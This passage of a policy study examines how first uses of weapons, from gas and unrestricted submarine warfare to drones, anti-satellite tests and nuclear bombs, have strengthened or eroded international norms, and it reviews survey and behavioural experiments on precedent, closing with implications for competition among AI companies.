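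Before 1914, the law of naval war required a warship to get a merchant crew to safety before sinking their ship. A submarine that surfaced to do this gave up its main advantage. In February 1915, Germany announced that its submarines would sink merchant ships around Britain without warning. It restricted the campaign after the United States protested the sinking of the liner *Lusitania*, which killed nearly 1,200 people, but lifted the restrictions in February 1917. The United States declared war two months later.

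Germany therefore suffered heavily for going first, and by 1936 the main naval powers had restated the old rule. But the rule broke down in the next war. Germany dropped most of its restrictions within months, British submarines began sinking ships without warning off Norway in 1940, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan on the day of the attack on Pearl Harbor. After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the submarine rules, but it did not count this towards his sentence because Britain and the United States had waged submarine warfare in the same way.

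The bombing of cities spread sooner. German airships and aircraft bombed Belgian and French towns in 1914, and French aircraft were bombing German towns within a year. In September 1939 President Franklin Roosevelt asked the warring governments to spare civilians, and Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany bombed Warsaw that month and Rotterdam the following May, and Britain began attacking industry in the Ruhr. In August 1940 some German crews dropped bombs on London, apparently by mistake. British aircraft bombed Berlin the next night, and two weeks later Germany began bombing London systematically.

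The political scientist Jeffrey Legro compared submarine warfare, city bombing and gas in the Second World War. Governments thought all three were militarily important but at first tried to limit them. The limits on submarines and bombing collapsed, but the major powers in Europe never used gas against each other on the battlefield.

Accidents happened in all three cases. On the day Britain declared war, a German submarine sank the liner *Athenia* against orders. In December 1943, a German air raid on the Italian port of Bari hit an American ship loaded with mustard gas, and the gas killed dozens of people. Neither side responded by starting a gas war.

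Legro explains the difference by what each armed service believed about how to win. The British air force had built its plans and identity around bombing, and the German submarine service around attacks on shipping. Most armies regarded gas as a nuisance that slowed their own troops. For the air force and the submarine service, the benefit *B* in the follower's calculation was already high, so an accident influenced them less as an example than as an occasion to carry out existing plans. Similarly, American forces owned DU and planned to use it against tanks well before 1991.

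Fear of retaliation, the obvious alternative explanation for the restraint over gas, does not seem sufficient. Both sides also had bombers, and the same fear did not stop them from bombing each other's cities. Price and Tannenwald (1996), in *The Culture of National Security*, also note that the United States did not gas Japanese troops even though Japan posed no threat of retaliating with gas. They find the same restraint in the Korean War and in France's wars in Indochina and Algeria.

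The law on bombing became stricter after 1945, and a 1977 treaty forbids armies to treat a whole city as a single target. Bombing also became more accurate. Wrage's *Compliance with Aerial Bombing Norms* reports that American bomber crews early in the Second World War joked that they could hit any city, as long as it was big enough. A modern crew can aim at one floor of a building. An air force that can hit a factory has less to gain from burning the district around it, so some of today's restraint probably comes from better aim. Russia's attacks on Ukrainian cities show that this restraint is far from universal.

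### Drones and anti-satellite missiles

In November 2002, a CIA drone fired a missile at a car in Yemen, killing a suspected al-Qaeda leader and five other people. American drones had already attacked targets in Afghanistan, but the United States was not fighting a war in Yemen. A United Nations investigator called the attack a clear case of extrajudicial killing, and Sweden's foreign minister called it a summary execution. Most governments did not object publicly.

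Sixteen months earlier, the American ambassador to Israel had condemned Israel's killings of Palestinian militants in almost the same words. The United States had gone from criticising such killings to carrying them out, which probably lowered the penalty others expected for them by more than a first use by a smaller state would have.

Many countries still took years to follow, mainly because few of them had armed drones. Britain killed one of its own citizens with a drone in Syria in August 2015, before Parliament had approved military action there. It told the UN Security Council that it had acted in self-defence, a justification the United States had often given for its own strikes. Pakistan first used an armed drone the next month, and Nigeria did so in early 2016. Dozens of countries now have armed drones.

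Most later users, however, were not imitating the attack in Yemen. Pakistan and Nigeria attacked insurgents on their own territory, and no norm had ever forbidden armies to fire missiles from drones. The relevant norm forbids killing suspects in countries where the attacker is not at war. Britain's adoption of the American argument suggests that this norm now protects fewer people.

In January 2007 China destroyed one of its old weather satellites with an anti-satellite missile, scattering more than 3,000 trackable pieces of debris. The United States and the Soviet Union had tested anti-satellite weapons during the Cold War, so China's test ended a pause that had lasted since an American test in 1985. Thirteen months later, the United States shot down one of its own failing satellites, saying that the fuel on board could endanger people. India destroyed a satellite in 2019, and Russia did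 so in 2021. Debris from the Russian test forced the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, to shelter in their capsules.

In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out any more destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. That December, 155 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution asking others to make the same promise, and more than thirty-five countries have done so. China, Russia and India had not joined them by the end of 2025.

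The United States gave up little by making the promise, because it had already shown that its missiles worked. The promise also covers only tests, so a government that makes it may still attack satellites in a war. But debris endangers the satellites of the country that creates it, which gives even a selfish government some reason to stop. A follower's *H*, the weight it gives to the harm it would add, is therefore higher here than for most weapons.

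### Nuclear weapons after 1945

Other governments built the atomic bomb after the United States did, but none has used it in war. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. In *If the Nuclear Taboo Gets Broken*, the political scientist George Quester (2005) finds, as Tannenwald does, that the norm against use formed slowly. He dates the first sense of a barrier to the late 1950s.

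The atomic bombings were unusual because Japan had no atomic bomb and surrendered within days. The cycle of retaliation that spread the use of gas in 1915 therefore could not begin. By the time a second country had the weapon, any country that used it had to expect nuclear retaliation.

Scholars disagree about how much of the later restraint came from fear of retaliation. An essay in War on the Rocks, a website on security policy, argues that leaders never saw a clear advantage in a nuclear strike because retaliation would follow. Biggs (2024) treats deterrence and the taboo as complementary, since both make nuclear weapons less attractive to use. Tannenwald's cases suggest that fear of retaliation cannot explain all of the restraint, but it probably explains much of the restraint between the superpowers.

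Nobody punished the United States for bombing Hiroshima, yet the taboo against using nuclear weapons grew afterwards into the strongest weapons taboo in the world. This suggests that an unpunished first use does not necessarily weaken a norm.

### Tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam

In 1961 the Kennedy administration was considering whether to spray herbicides over forests and crops in South Vietnam. Secretary of State Dean Rusk advised the president that spraying was lawful and that Britain had set a precedent by spraying crops from the air in its war against insurgents in Malaya. His advice is a rare written example of an official citing a precedent as a reason to act. The military reasons for spraying did not depend on Malaya, but the British example removed a possible objection.

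During the Vietnam War, American aircraft sprayed more than 70 million litres of herbicide between 1962 and 1971. From 1965 American troops also used large amounts of tear gas, often to drive enemy soldiers out of tunnels and bunkers that other weapons could not reach. The United States had not yet ratified the Geneva Protocol and argued that it covered neither herbicides nor tear gas. In 1969 the UN General Assembly rejected this reading by 80 votes to 3, with 36 abstentions.

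American scientists campaigned against the spraying, and the Senate would not approve the Geneva Protocol while the government insisted on the two exceptions. In 1974, President Gerald Ford's administration told the Senate that it would renounce the first use of herbicides in war, except to clear vegetation in and around American bases. It would also renounce the first use of tear gas, except to save lives in defensive situations, such as rescuing downed pilots or controlling rioting prisoners. The Senate approved the protocol that December, Ford ratified it in January 1975, and an executive order in April formalised the policy. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 then banned tear gas as a method of warfare for every state that joined, but still allowed police to use it. The convention's preamble recognises the ban on herbicides in war.

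The norm therefore covered more after ten years of American use than before. Neither chemical had won the war, so the armed forces lost little by giving them up. The opposition also came from inside the United States and had a specific aim, ratification of the protocol, which required the government to change its position.

### A ban before any use: blinding lasers

In the early 1990s several armies were developing lasers that could permanently blind soldiers, and by 1995 a Chinese company was offering one for sale. The International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch campaigned against these weapons, and in October 1995 governments adopted a treaty protocol banning lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. The United States cancelled a laser rifle programme the same month. No use of a blinding laser in battle had been confirmed before the ban, and none has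 been since.

The protocol defines the weapon by its purpose, as the 1979 draft on radiological weapons did. Armies may still dazzle people temporarily or use lasers to guide bombs, even if this sometimes damages eyesight. This probably made the ban easier to accept, because armies kept the lasers they valued most. But there was no first use and no strong military demand for the weapon, so the case provides little evidence about whether the norm would survive either.

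### Chemical weapons from Iraq to Syria

Iraq invaded Iran in 1980 and was on the defensive within two years. Its forces reportedly used tear gas against massed Iranian attacks in 1982, mustard gas in 1983 and the nerve agent tabun in 1984. Gsponer feared that DU would lead to the same kind of shift, from a weapon many people tolerated to a much deadlier one, although Iraq's shift happened within one army at war.

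UN investigators confirmed the use of mustard gas and tabun in March 1984. The Security Council did not name Iraq as the user until 1986, and it never imposed sanctions over the attacks. The United States wanted to prevent an Iranian victory and gave Iraq intelligence, knowing Iraq was using gas. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja with chemical weapons, killing several thousand people. Iraq's conduct fits well with Panke and Petersohn's argument that unpunished violations lead to more violations.

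The idea that a first use erodes a taboo fits the conduct of other countries less well. Iran started a chemical weapons programme during its war with Iraq, but investigators never confirmed that it used the weapons. No other state carried out a long campaign of chemical attacks until Syria, about thirty years after Iraq first used mustard gas. In the meantime, governments negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans making and possessing the weapons as well as using them. More than 190 states have joined, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that they comply.

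Horror at Halabja helped the negotiations. Self-interest also helped, because the major powers had little use for chemical weapons once they had nuclear ones, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Erosion of the Norm of Using Chemical Weapons*.

Syria had built its chemical stockpile mainly to deter Israel, but its government used the weapons at home after civil war broke out. On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed at least several hundred people, and perhaps 1,400, in the Damascus suburbs of Ghouta. President Barack Obama, who had earlier called chemical attacks a "red line", threatened air strikes. Syria avoided them by agreeing, under pressure from Russia and the United States, to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and hand over its stockpile (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026).

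The attacks continued, but Syrian forces now mostly used chlorine, which is less lethal and has so many industrial uses that the convention lets states own it. Researchers at the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin counted 336 chemical attacks in the war by early 2019 and blamed nearly all of them on the government. About 90 per cent came after Ghouta. Syria had also kept some sarin and used it in April 2017, killing more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian airbase in response, and a year later joined Britain and France in further strikes after a chlorine attack on Douma.

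The threat of punishment in 2013 therefore reduced the deadliness of the attacks more than their number. Syria gave up most of its nerve agents, which could kill hundreds of people in a night, and found that frequent small chlorine attacks seldom brought a military response.

Formal penalties for chemical attacks in Syria came slowly. In 2018 the members of the OPCW authorized it to identify who had carried out the attacks, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. The investigators' fifth report, on an attack on the town of Kafr Zeita in October 2016, was published in January 2026, more than a year after the government responsible had lost power. The investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one gas cylinder there, injuring 35 people, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive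 Council* (2026).

Bashar al-Assad's successors have cooperated with inspectors, but by March 2026 the OPCW had resolved only 7 of 26 outstanding questions about the old programme, which may have involved more than 100 sites. Syria regained its vote in July. In August, OPCW teams confirmed that Syria had destroyed 42 undeclared aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

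### Tear gas in Ukraine

Ukraine and Russia have accused each other of chemical attacks since 2022. In May 2024 the OPCW still considered both sides' claims "insufficiently substantiated", as The Kyiv Independent reported. That November it confirmed the presence of CS, a common tear gas, in samples from the front line. The Moscow Times (2025) describes this as the first confirmed use of a riot-control gas in the areas of active fighting. The OPCW made similar findings in February and June 2025.

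The OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025) describes the incident behind the June finding. On 28 February 2025, Ukrainian border guards near the village of Mariivka intercepted the video signal of a small drone flying towards their dugout and shot it down when it was about 30 metres away. Investigators recovered two gas grenades, soil, plants and the remains of the drone, and OPCW experts interviewed six people. Two laboratories separately found CS or related chemicals in the grenades and in the soil and plants beside them, as well as traces on the drone's frame.

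The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* notes that the inspectors did not name the army responsible. A drone that approached a Ukrainian dugout from the Russian-held side of the river was very probably Russian. But the OPCW has a mandate to identify perpetrators only in Syria, and its members would have to decide to extend it.

The claims about scale come from Ukraine, which had recorded more than 12,500 incidents by March 2026 (Ukraine, 2026). When the count was just under 11,000, Ukraine reported that 2,862 soldiers had sought medical care, about one for every four incidents. That ratio fits the purpose Ukraine (2026) describes, which is to force soldiers out of shelters. Used this way, the gas causes few deaths itself but exposes people to other weapons, as it did in Vietnam.

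The United States and Britain have also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War. The OPCW has not confirmed this. If it did, the case would be much more serious, because the convention bans chloropicrin as a weapon in all circumstances, while police forces around the world use CS.

### Has the chemical norm eroded?

The Foreign Policy Research Institute argues that the norm against chemical weapons is "eroding fast". Apart from Syria, its main evidence is two assassination plots. In 2017, attackers killed Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, with the nerve agent VX at an airport in Malaysia. The next year, Russian agents poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in England with Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. More recently, five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny,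 who died in prison in 2024, had been poisoned with a toxin first found in frogs.

The institute is right that governments have broken the rule repeatedly and that enforcement has been uneven. But none of the accused governments has claimed a right to use chemical weapons. Syria denied its attacks, and Russia denies its own and accuses Ukraine. In November 2026 Russia's representative to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, said that Ukraine's sponsors were trying to hide Ukraine's use of poisonous substances, according to RIA Novosti's *Спонсоры Киева пытаются скрыть преступления, заявил постпред России в ОЗХО* (2026). Whether or not the accusation is true, it would be pointless if chemical weapons had become acceptable. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann consider a norm eroded when people stop calling violations violations, and by that standard the chemical norm is still in fairly good condition.

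Other states have also imposed some political consequences. In November 2026, Russia failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the OPCW's governing council. It received only 46 votes and lost to Poland and Estonia (UNN, *Россия в четвёртый раз подряд не вошла в Исполнительный совет ОЗХО*, 2026). This is embarrassing for a country that helped create the convention, but it is hardly enough to change how its army fights.

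A norm can clearly remain widely accepted while the restraint it produces weakens. Almost everyone still condemns chemical weapons, and no army has been shown to use nerve agents in Ukraine, despite years of intense fighting. But restraint has weakened for less lethal agents such as tear gas and chlorine, which a government can use and then deny using. The norm has therefore partly eroded if erosion means a loss of restraint, though there is little sign of a change in belief.

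### Leaving the landmine and cluster-munition treaties

The norms against antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions have also weakened in another way, as countries have left or suspended the treaties that ban these weapons. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the 1997 treaty against antipersonnel mines that December, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations under the mine treaty, although the treaty has no provision for this.

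Armies had used both weapons for generations, so no first use prompted these decisions. The governments said they were responding to the threat from Russia, which had never joined either treaty and had laid enormous numbers of mines in Ukraine. The threat led them to expect more benefit from mines along their borders, and it made going without a weapon their likely enemy had riskier.

Other countries' example may still have influenced these governments. The defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended leaving the mine treaty in March 2025, and Finland announced its intention to leave two weeks later. Each government probably expected less criticism because others were leaving too. But all five faced the same threat at the same time, so the timing is not enough to tell whether they imitated one another or acted for the same reason. Norway also borders Russia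 and decided to stay, which suggests that the threat alone did not determine whether a country left.

These governments gave the required notice and did not break the treaties they left. Leaving openly may damage the norm more than a secret violation would, because they declared publicly that a responsible democracy could need the weapons. The effects may also spread. *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Yusupov, 2026) reported new threats of countries acquiring cluster munitions.

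### What would follow a new nuclear attack

Writing in 2005, Quester put the chance of reaching 2045 without nuclear use at three in five. If the risk were the same every year, the annual risk *p* would satisfy

(1 − *p*)⁴⁰ = 0.6

which gives about 1.3 per cent. At that rate, the chance of getting through the nineteen years that remain is about 78 per cent. These odds are a judgment, not a measurement, and Quester's main interest was in what would happen to the taboo if the worst occurred.

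Quester accepts that one nuclear attack would make others more thinkable. But he argues that the world could come to see nuclear use as unthinkable again, depending on how governments reacted. If they punished the attacker by making it lose the war or the territory it was fighting for, the experience could renew the taboo. If they acquiesced, other governments would have a reason to acquire and use nuclear weapons. As encouraging parallels, he mentions that few countries acquired the bomb after India and Pakistan tested theirs in 1998, and that the Falklands War of 1982 did not bring back frequent battles at sea.

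The right reaction would depend on the circumstances. In an ambiguous case, such as a bomb that scattered nuclear waste or a conventional attack on a nuclear power station, Quester suggests encouraging the world to decide that nobody had broken the taboo. If a nuclear weapon killed few or no civilians, for instance by destroying an incoming missile, it might be best to accept that use while condemning all others. After an accident or a terrorist attack, governments might need to share technology for controlling warheads, even with countries that should not have had them. If two countries were destroying each other's cities, stopping the war would matter more than punishing whoever started it.

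Gsponer thinks that treating a radioactive weapon as ordinary weakens the nuclear taboo. Quester instead advises refusing to count a borderline weapon as nuclear, because this can protect the taboo by keeping anyone from learning that it has failed. The record of DU fits Quester's view at least as well, since governments classed the ammunition as conventional and the taboo held.

The suggestion about uses that kill few civilians is riskier. The present taboo is clear because it covers every nuclear explosion. If governments accepted an explosion high in the atmosphere, someone could propose a small one at sea and then another against troops in a desert, and each proposal would differ from the last only in degree.

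Quester's hopeful case also requires that others be able to punish the attacker. They might be able to punish a weak and isolated state, but an attacker with many warheads left could threaten anyone who tried. Even Syria, which had no nuclear weapons, escaped most penalties for years because Russia protected it.

### Comparing the cases

| Weapon and early use | Response | Time until others followed | The norm now |
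|---|---|---|---|
| City bombing, Germany, 1914 | Retaliation | Less than a year | Strong in law, often broken |
| Lethal gas, Germany, 1915 | Retaliation, then the 1925 ban | 5 months | Near-universal ban, with some violations |
| Submarine attacks without warning, Germany, 1915 | Protests, then American entry into the war | About 25 years | Rule survives, with uneven compliance |
| Atomic bomb, United States, 1945 | No punishment; opposition grew later | Nobody has followed | Very strong |
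| Herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam, United States, 1960s | UN vote and opposition at home | No similar herbicide campaign; tear gas by 1982 | Both banned in war; tear gas used in Ukraine |
| Chemical weapons against Iran, Iraq, 1983 | Weak condemnation | About 30 years for a similar campaign | Widely accepted, unevenly enforced |
| Drone killing in Yemen, United States, 2002 | Few objections | About 13 years for Britain | Weaker and disputed |
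| Destruction of a satellite, China, 2007 | Protests over debris | 13 months | Growing, without China, India or Russia |
| Blinding lasers | Ban in 1995, before any confirmed use | No first use | Intact |
| Mines and cluster munitions, treaty exits from 2025 | Criticism, no penalties | Months | Weaker near Russia |

Military value appears to matter most. Armies followed a first use quickly, or returned to the weapon later, when it did something they badly wanted, as with bombers, submarines and drones. They lost little by giving up herbicides and blinding lasers. But military value alone is not enough, because no other country has used the atomic bomb, and nothing in the table is more destructive.

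Whether the first user was punished is a poorer guide to later use than the theories suggest. Germany's submarine campaign in the First World War brought the United States into the war against it, yet three navies fought the same way a generation later. The United States was not punished for Hiroshima, and no other country has used nuclear weapons since. Punishment seems to work better when it targets a particular act, as when the threat of air strikes led Syria to give up most of its sarin.

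A clear line helps, provided that people can respect it without too much risk. "No nuclear weapons" and "no gas" were easy to recognise in the wars where they held. The submarine rule was also clear, but it required captains to surface and risk their boats, and they stopped obeying it. Where the line is blurred, governments have mostly tested how far they could go, with tear gas, chlorine and killings outside declared wars.

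A powerful country that uses a weapon first can give other countries an argument for using it too, as Britain did with crop spraying and the United States did with drones. It can also do more than most countries to repair a norm it has damaged. The United States helped to strengthen the rules on tear gas and anti-satellite tests after breaking or opposing them.

The table also suggests that whether and how soon a country follows a first use depends partly on whether it was the victim. The fastest followers, in the cases of gas and city bombing, were enemies retaliating in the same war. Countries that only watched usually took years to follow, if they did at all.

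These patterns rest on very few cases. Suppose a condition has no bearing on whether others follow, and a coin toss decides whether it is present in each of eight cases. The chance that it matches the outcome in at least seven of them is 9 in 256, or 3.5 per cent. Testing four such conditions gives a 13 per cent chance that at least one matches that well, and testing twenty gives a 51 per cent chance. A historian who knows that armies adopted a weapon can also easily judge it more useful for that reason.

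The cases are also not independent. Campaigners against nuclear weapons and tear gas could point to the earlier ban on poison gas, so one success may have produced several others. The choice of cases is biased too, because historians write mostly about weapons that spread or that governments banned. A weapon that an army tried once and everyone forgot would be good evidence that a first use can lead to nothing, but it is unlikely to appear in a table like this one.

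## Experiments on precedent and norm-breaking

Unlike historical cases, an experiment can directly estimate *p*₁ − *p*₀, the effect of a precedent, at least on a small scale. Researchers can tell a random half of their participants that someone has already broken a rule, tell the rest that nobody has, and compare their choices. Few experiments on weapons do this, and most vary something else, such as how effective the weapon is, so they provide only indirect evidence about precedent.

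### Public support for nuclear attacks

In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked a national sample of Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building nuclear weapons in a laboratory in Syria. The president could attack it with conventional missiles or with nuclear ones, which always had a 90 per cent chance of success. When the conventional attack was equally likely to succeed, 19 per cent of respondents preferred the nuclear one. This rose to 39 per cent when the conventional attack's chance of success was 70 per cent, and to 51 per cent when it was 45 per cent. If most Americans had regarded nuclear use as taboo in Tannenwald's sense, a difference in effectiveness would not have changed so many answers.

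Those who opposed nuclear use seemed to do so mainly because they feared a precedent that could lead other countries to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. This shows that people believe precedents have an effect, but it isn't evidence that they do. It also suggests that their restraint would be fragile after a first use, because someone who objects to a nuclear attack only because of the example it would set has much less reason to object once another country has set that example.

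Sagan and Valentino tested a harder choice in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). Respondents read about a war that Iran had started by attacking an American warship. The president could send the army on to Tehran, which would kill about 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender. About 59 per cent approved of the bombing, whether they read that it would kill 100,000 civilians or 2 million. War on the Rocks concluded that nobody should count on the public to restrain a president who wants to use force.

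Schwartz (2024) reports that researchers have found largely the same pattern in Britain, France and Israel. Opposition is stronger when the enemy also has nuclear weapons. Russians disapproved more of a nuclear attack than a conventional one in an imagined war with NATO. Most Americans and South Koreans opposed using nuclear weapons first against Russia or North Korea, even after those countries had threatened to use theirs. Schwartz regards these as easy tests of the norm, because respondents may simply have feared retaliation.

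Opinions on nuclear use also shift easily. Support falls when researchers remind people of ethical rules, describe the victims vividly, or report that leaders are opposed. *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) describes a study in which telling people about both the long record of non-use and the immorality of nuclear weapons could make the weapons' military advantages less appealing. If the record itself has this effect, a first use would remove one of the arguments that make people more cautious.

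Schwartz's experiments, three in the United States and one in India, varied which country launched the nuclear attack. Respondents were as likely to approve of an attack by an ally or partner as of one by their own government, and judged it no less moral. They were less supportive of attacks by countries that were neither allies nor partners, but this was also true of conventional attacks, so the drop in support had little to do with nuclear weapons.

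If voters judge a nuclear attack by who launched it, a follower with powerful friends can expect little pressure from the public in those countries, which would reduce the penalty *P* it expects. Russia and Ukraine seem to have judged depleted uranium similarly. Schwartz did not ask whether an ally's nuclear attack would make respondents more willing to support one by their own government.

### Nuclear, chemical and cyber weapons compared

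Allison and colleagues compared six types of weapon in an online survey of 1,046 American adults in January 2023. Respondents imagined that Japan was fighting China and Russia over resources in the East China Sea, and that the United States might attack a factory making weapons for one of Japan's opponents. Each person judged ten pairs of possible attacks. The weapon, the target country, the chance of success (65 or 95 per cent) and the number of deaths ("some", "many" or "a massive amount") varied at random, so the researchers could separate dislike of a weapon from dislike of its expected effects in a particular attack.

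The number of deaths had the largest effect on support. But even with deaths and effectiveness held constant, people preferred cyber attacks, followed by conventional attacks, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and nuclear weapons. When choosing between a nuclear attack with a 95 per cent chance of success and a non-nuclear attack with a 65 per cent chance, 76 per cent chose the non-nuclear attack.

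This aversion is much stronger than the one Press and his colleagues found ten years earlier. Allison and colleagues suggest that people are less willing to tolerate nuclear weapons when they have more alternatives to choose from. Their scenario also involved two nuclear-armed enemies, whereas al-Qaeda in Syria could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons, so the difference between the studies is not evidence that the taboo has grown stronger.

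Researchers disagree about whether chemical or nuclear weapons repel people more. Smetana and colleagues found in 2023 that Americans were more averse to chemical weapons, possibly because they associate these weapons with "rogue" states. Allison and colleagues found the opposite, though by only about 0.14 standard deviations. Neither result fits the idea that people object to weapons simply in proportion to the destruction they cause, since a nuclear weapon can kill far more people than a chemical one.

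People therefore seem to react partly to a weapon's category. This supports one part of the argument about depleted uranium, that its classification matters. People who think of a DU round as conventional ammunition will probably judge it as they judge other shells, but they may judge it much more harshly if they think of it as radioactive. Nobody in this experiment judged DU, so the size of that difference is unknown.

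The preference for cyber attacks suggests that the American public would do little to punish a government for using them first. The same researchers warn in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?* that this tolerance may depend on most cyber attacks having been limited and nearly bloodless. They think people could come to see cyber operations more like cluster munitions if AI-enabled attacks caused large infrastructure failures or lasting disruption for civilians.

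The scenario specified that nobody had yet used nuclear, chemical or biological weapons in the conflict. The results for those weapons therefore cover only first use, and cannot show how people would feel about using them after someone else had.

### When the other side has already done it

Studies of prisoners of war come closer to testing a precedent. The laws of war forbid a government to mistreat prisoners even if the enemy does. *How Reciprocity and International Humanitarian Law affect American Opinion* (Chu 2019) describes survey experiments in which Americans' views on how to treat prisoners nevertheless depended on how the enemy behaved. The effect was largest among people who believed that the United States had legally committed itself to humane treatment, apparently because they understood this as a commitment both sides had to keep.

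A legal rule could then make a breach more likely to spread among those who respect the law, because they see the other side's violation as releasing them from their own obligation. A separate survey experiment in Chilton's *The Laws of War and Public Opinion* gives qualified support to the related idea that democracies may comply with the laws of war when they expect the enemy to do the same.

Surveys that compare people or countries, rather than randomly varying what people read, suggest that law has a stronger effect. Wallace's *Condemning or Condoning the Perpetrators* used surveys from several countries with recent or continuing conflicts and found that people who knew the laws of war were less likely to support abuses, especially of prisoners. The two findings are compatible, because people who know the law may be more opposed to abuse on average but also more willing to make an exception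 when the enemy breaks the law first.

Living close to violations does not necessarily make people accept them either. In a 2016 Red Cross survey of 17,000 people in 16 countries, only 14 per cent of Ukrainians and 16 per cent of Afghans considered torture "part of war", though both countries were at war at the time (World Economic Forum, *America is more accepting of torture than most other countries*, 2016). Unlike a distant public, people who might become victims have a personal reason to value the rule against torture.

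The political scientist Michael Horowitz has tested something similar with autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. In Duck of Minerva (2016), he writes that support for these weapons rises when people read that they are necessary, for example because other countries are already developing them. According to *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* in The Colgate Maroon-News, Horowitz told students at Colgate University that when people learned that America's adversaries were developing and deploying the technology, "all of a sudden those moral qualms go away".

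This is probably the closest any weapons experiment comes to the situation of a follower in an AI race. But learning that a rival has the technology suggests both that others regard the weapon as acceptable, which lowers the expected penalty *P*, and that the United States will be at a disadvantage without it, which raises *L*, the loss from lagging behind. To separate the two effects, researchers would need a condition in which a distant country with no quarrel with the United States had deployed the weapon. If support still rose, the reason would be the precedent rather than the threat.

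More recent surveys on military AI have not settled the matter:

- In *AI on the Battlefield?*, a survey of 2,500 Americans, people who saw more competition from other countries were more supportive of lethal autonomous weapons. This is a correlation, and people who already favour military strength may also notice rivals more.
- A preregistered experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China varied whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, this made no significant difference to support. The experiment varied who the enemy was, and not whether it had used such weapons.
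- *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) draws on a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, carried out that January. It compares military uses of AI that differ in how lethal and how automated they are, and relates support for them to people's general attitudes. It does not isolate the effect of an adversary going first.

The prisoner experiments measure retaliation rather than imitation. A respondent who wants to treat an enemy's prisoners as badly as the enemy treats American ones might not want to mistreat prisoners after reading that two other countries had mistreated each other's. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about how a first use affects countries that only watched.

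### Watching other people break rules

Several experiments have measured how people behave after seeing someone else break a rule, whereas surveys record what people say they would approve of. The rules in these experiments are much less serious than those of war.

In one such study, published in 2022 by Cristina Bicchieri, Eugen Dimant, Simon Gächter and Daniele Nosenzo, participants could give money to a charity or take money from it, and saw what others had done. When participants felt no connection with one another, they copied people who took money but ignored people who gave it, so compliance fell quickly. When they felt some connection, they copied both, and compliance stopped falling.

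The first result suggests that if people respond only to violations, each violation can lead others to break the norm, and nothing leads them back to compliance. The second suggests that a breach does less damage when group members identify with one another and can see that most of them still comply. For a norm between rival governments or companies, publicising restraint might therefore matter as much as condemning the breach, but only if the rivals feel that they belong to the same group.

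The 2008 experiments by Kees Keizer, Siegwart Lindenberg and Linda Steg are the closest test of Gsponer's claim that breaking one norm weakens a related one. The researchers arranged signs of disorder in public places in Groningen, in the Netherlands, and recorded whether passers-by then broke a different rule.

| Sign of disorder | Rule that passers-by could break | Share breaking it in an orderly setting | Share breaking it in a disorderly setting |
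|---|---|---|---|
| Graffiti near a sign forbidding it | Littering | 33% | 69% |
| Bicycles locked to a fence despite a ban | Using a closed-off entrance | 27% | 82% |
| Shopping trolleys left in a car park | Littering | 30% | 58% |
| Graffiti on a postbox | Stealing an envelope that visibly contained €5 | 13% | 27% |

The last result is the most striking because theft is a more serious offence than graffiti. It suggests that tolerance of a minor violation can spread to a worse one.

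The psychologists Jelte Wicherts and Marjan Bakker later criticised the methods and statistics of this research. Field experiments on busy streets are hard to control because passers-by see one another. One person who drops a leaflet may lead the next few to do the same, so a hundred people who walk past the same spot are not a hundred independent observations. Even if the effect is as large as Keizer's team reported, it may arise because people infer from graffiti that nobody is watching the street. That inference does not carry over to weapons, since a government's use of a DU round in a war gives no reason to think that a nuclear explosion would go unnoticed.

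Damon Centola and colleagues studied how many people it takes to overturn a convention. In 2018 they put 194 people into ten online groups, where pairs of players repeatedly tried to choose the same name for a face in a photograph. Players earned money when their choices matched and lost it when they did not. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers introduced accomplices who always used a different one. The new name took over in groups where accomplices made up at least about 25 per cent of the members, and failed in the others.

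This resembles the threshold cascades in Granovetter's model, in which one more participant can change the result for the whole group. The 25 per cent figure should not be applied to AI companies, because their incentives differ from the players'. In a group of six companies, it would mean that one defector (17 per cent) is harmless and two (33 per cent) are enough to overturn the norm. A player who uses an unusual name loses money unless others switch too, whereas a company that releases a hazardous model may profit precisely because its rivals have not. The convention in the experiment was also only minutes old, and no one had any moral reason to prefer it.

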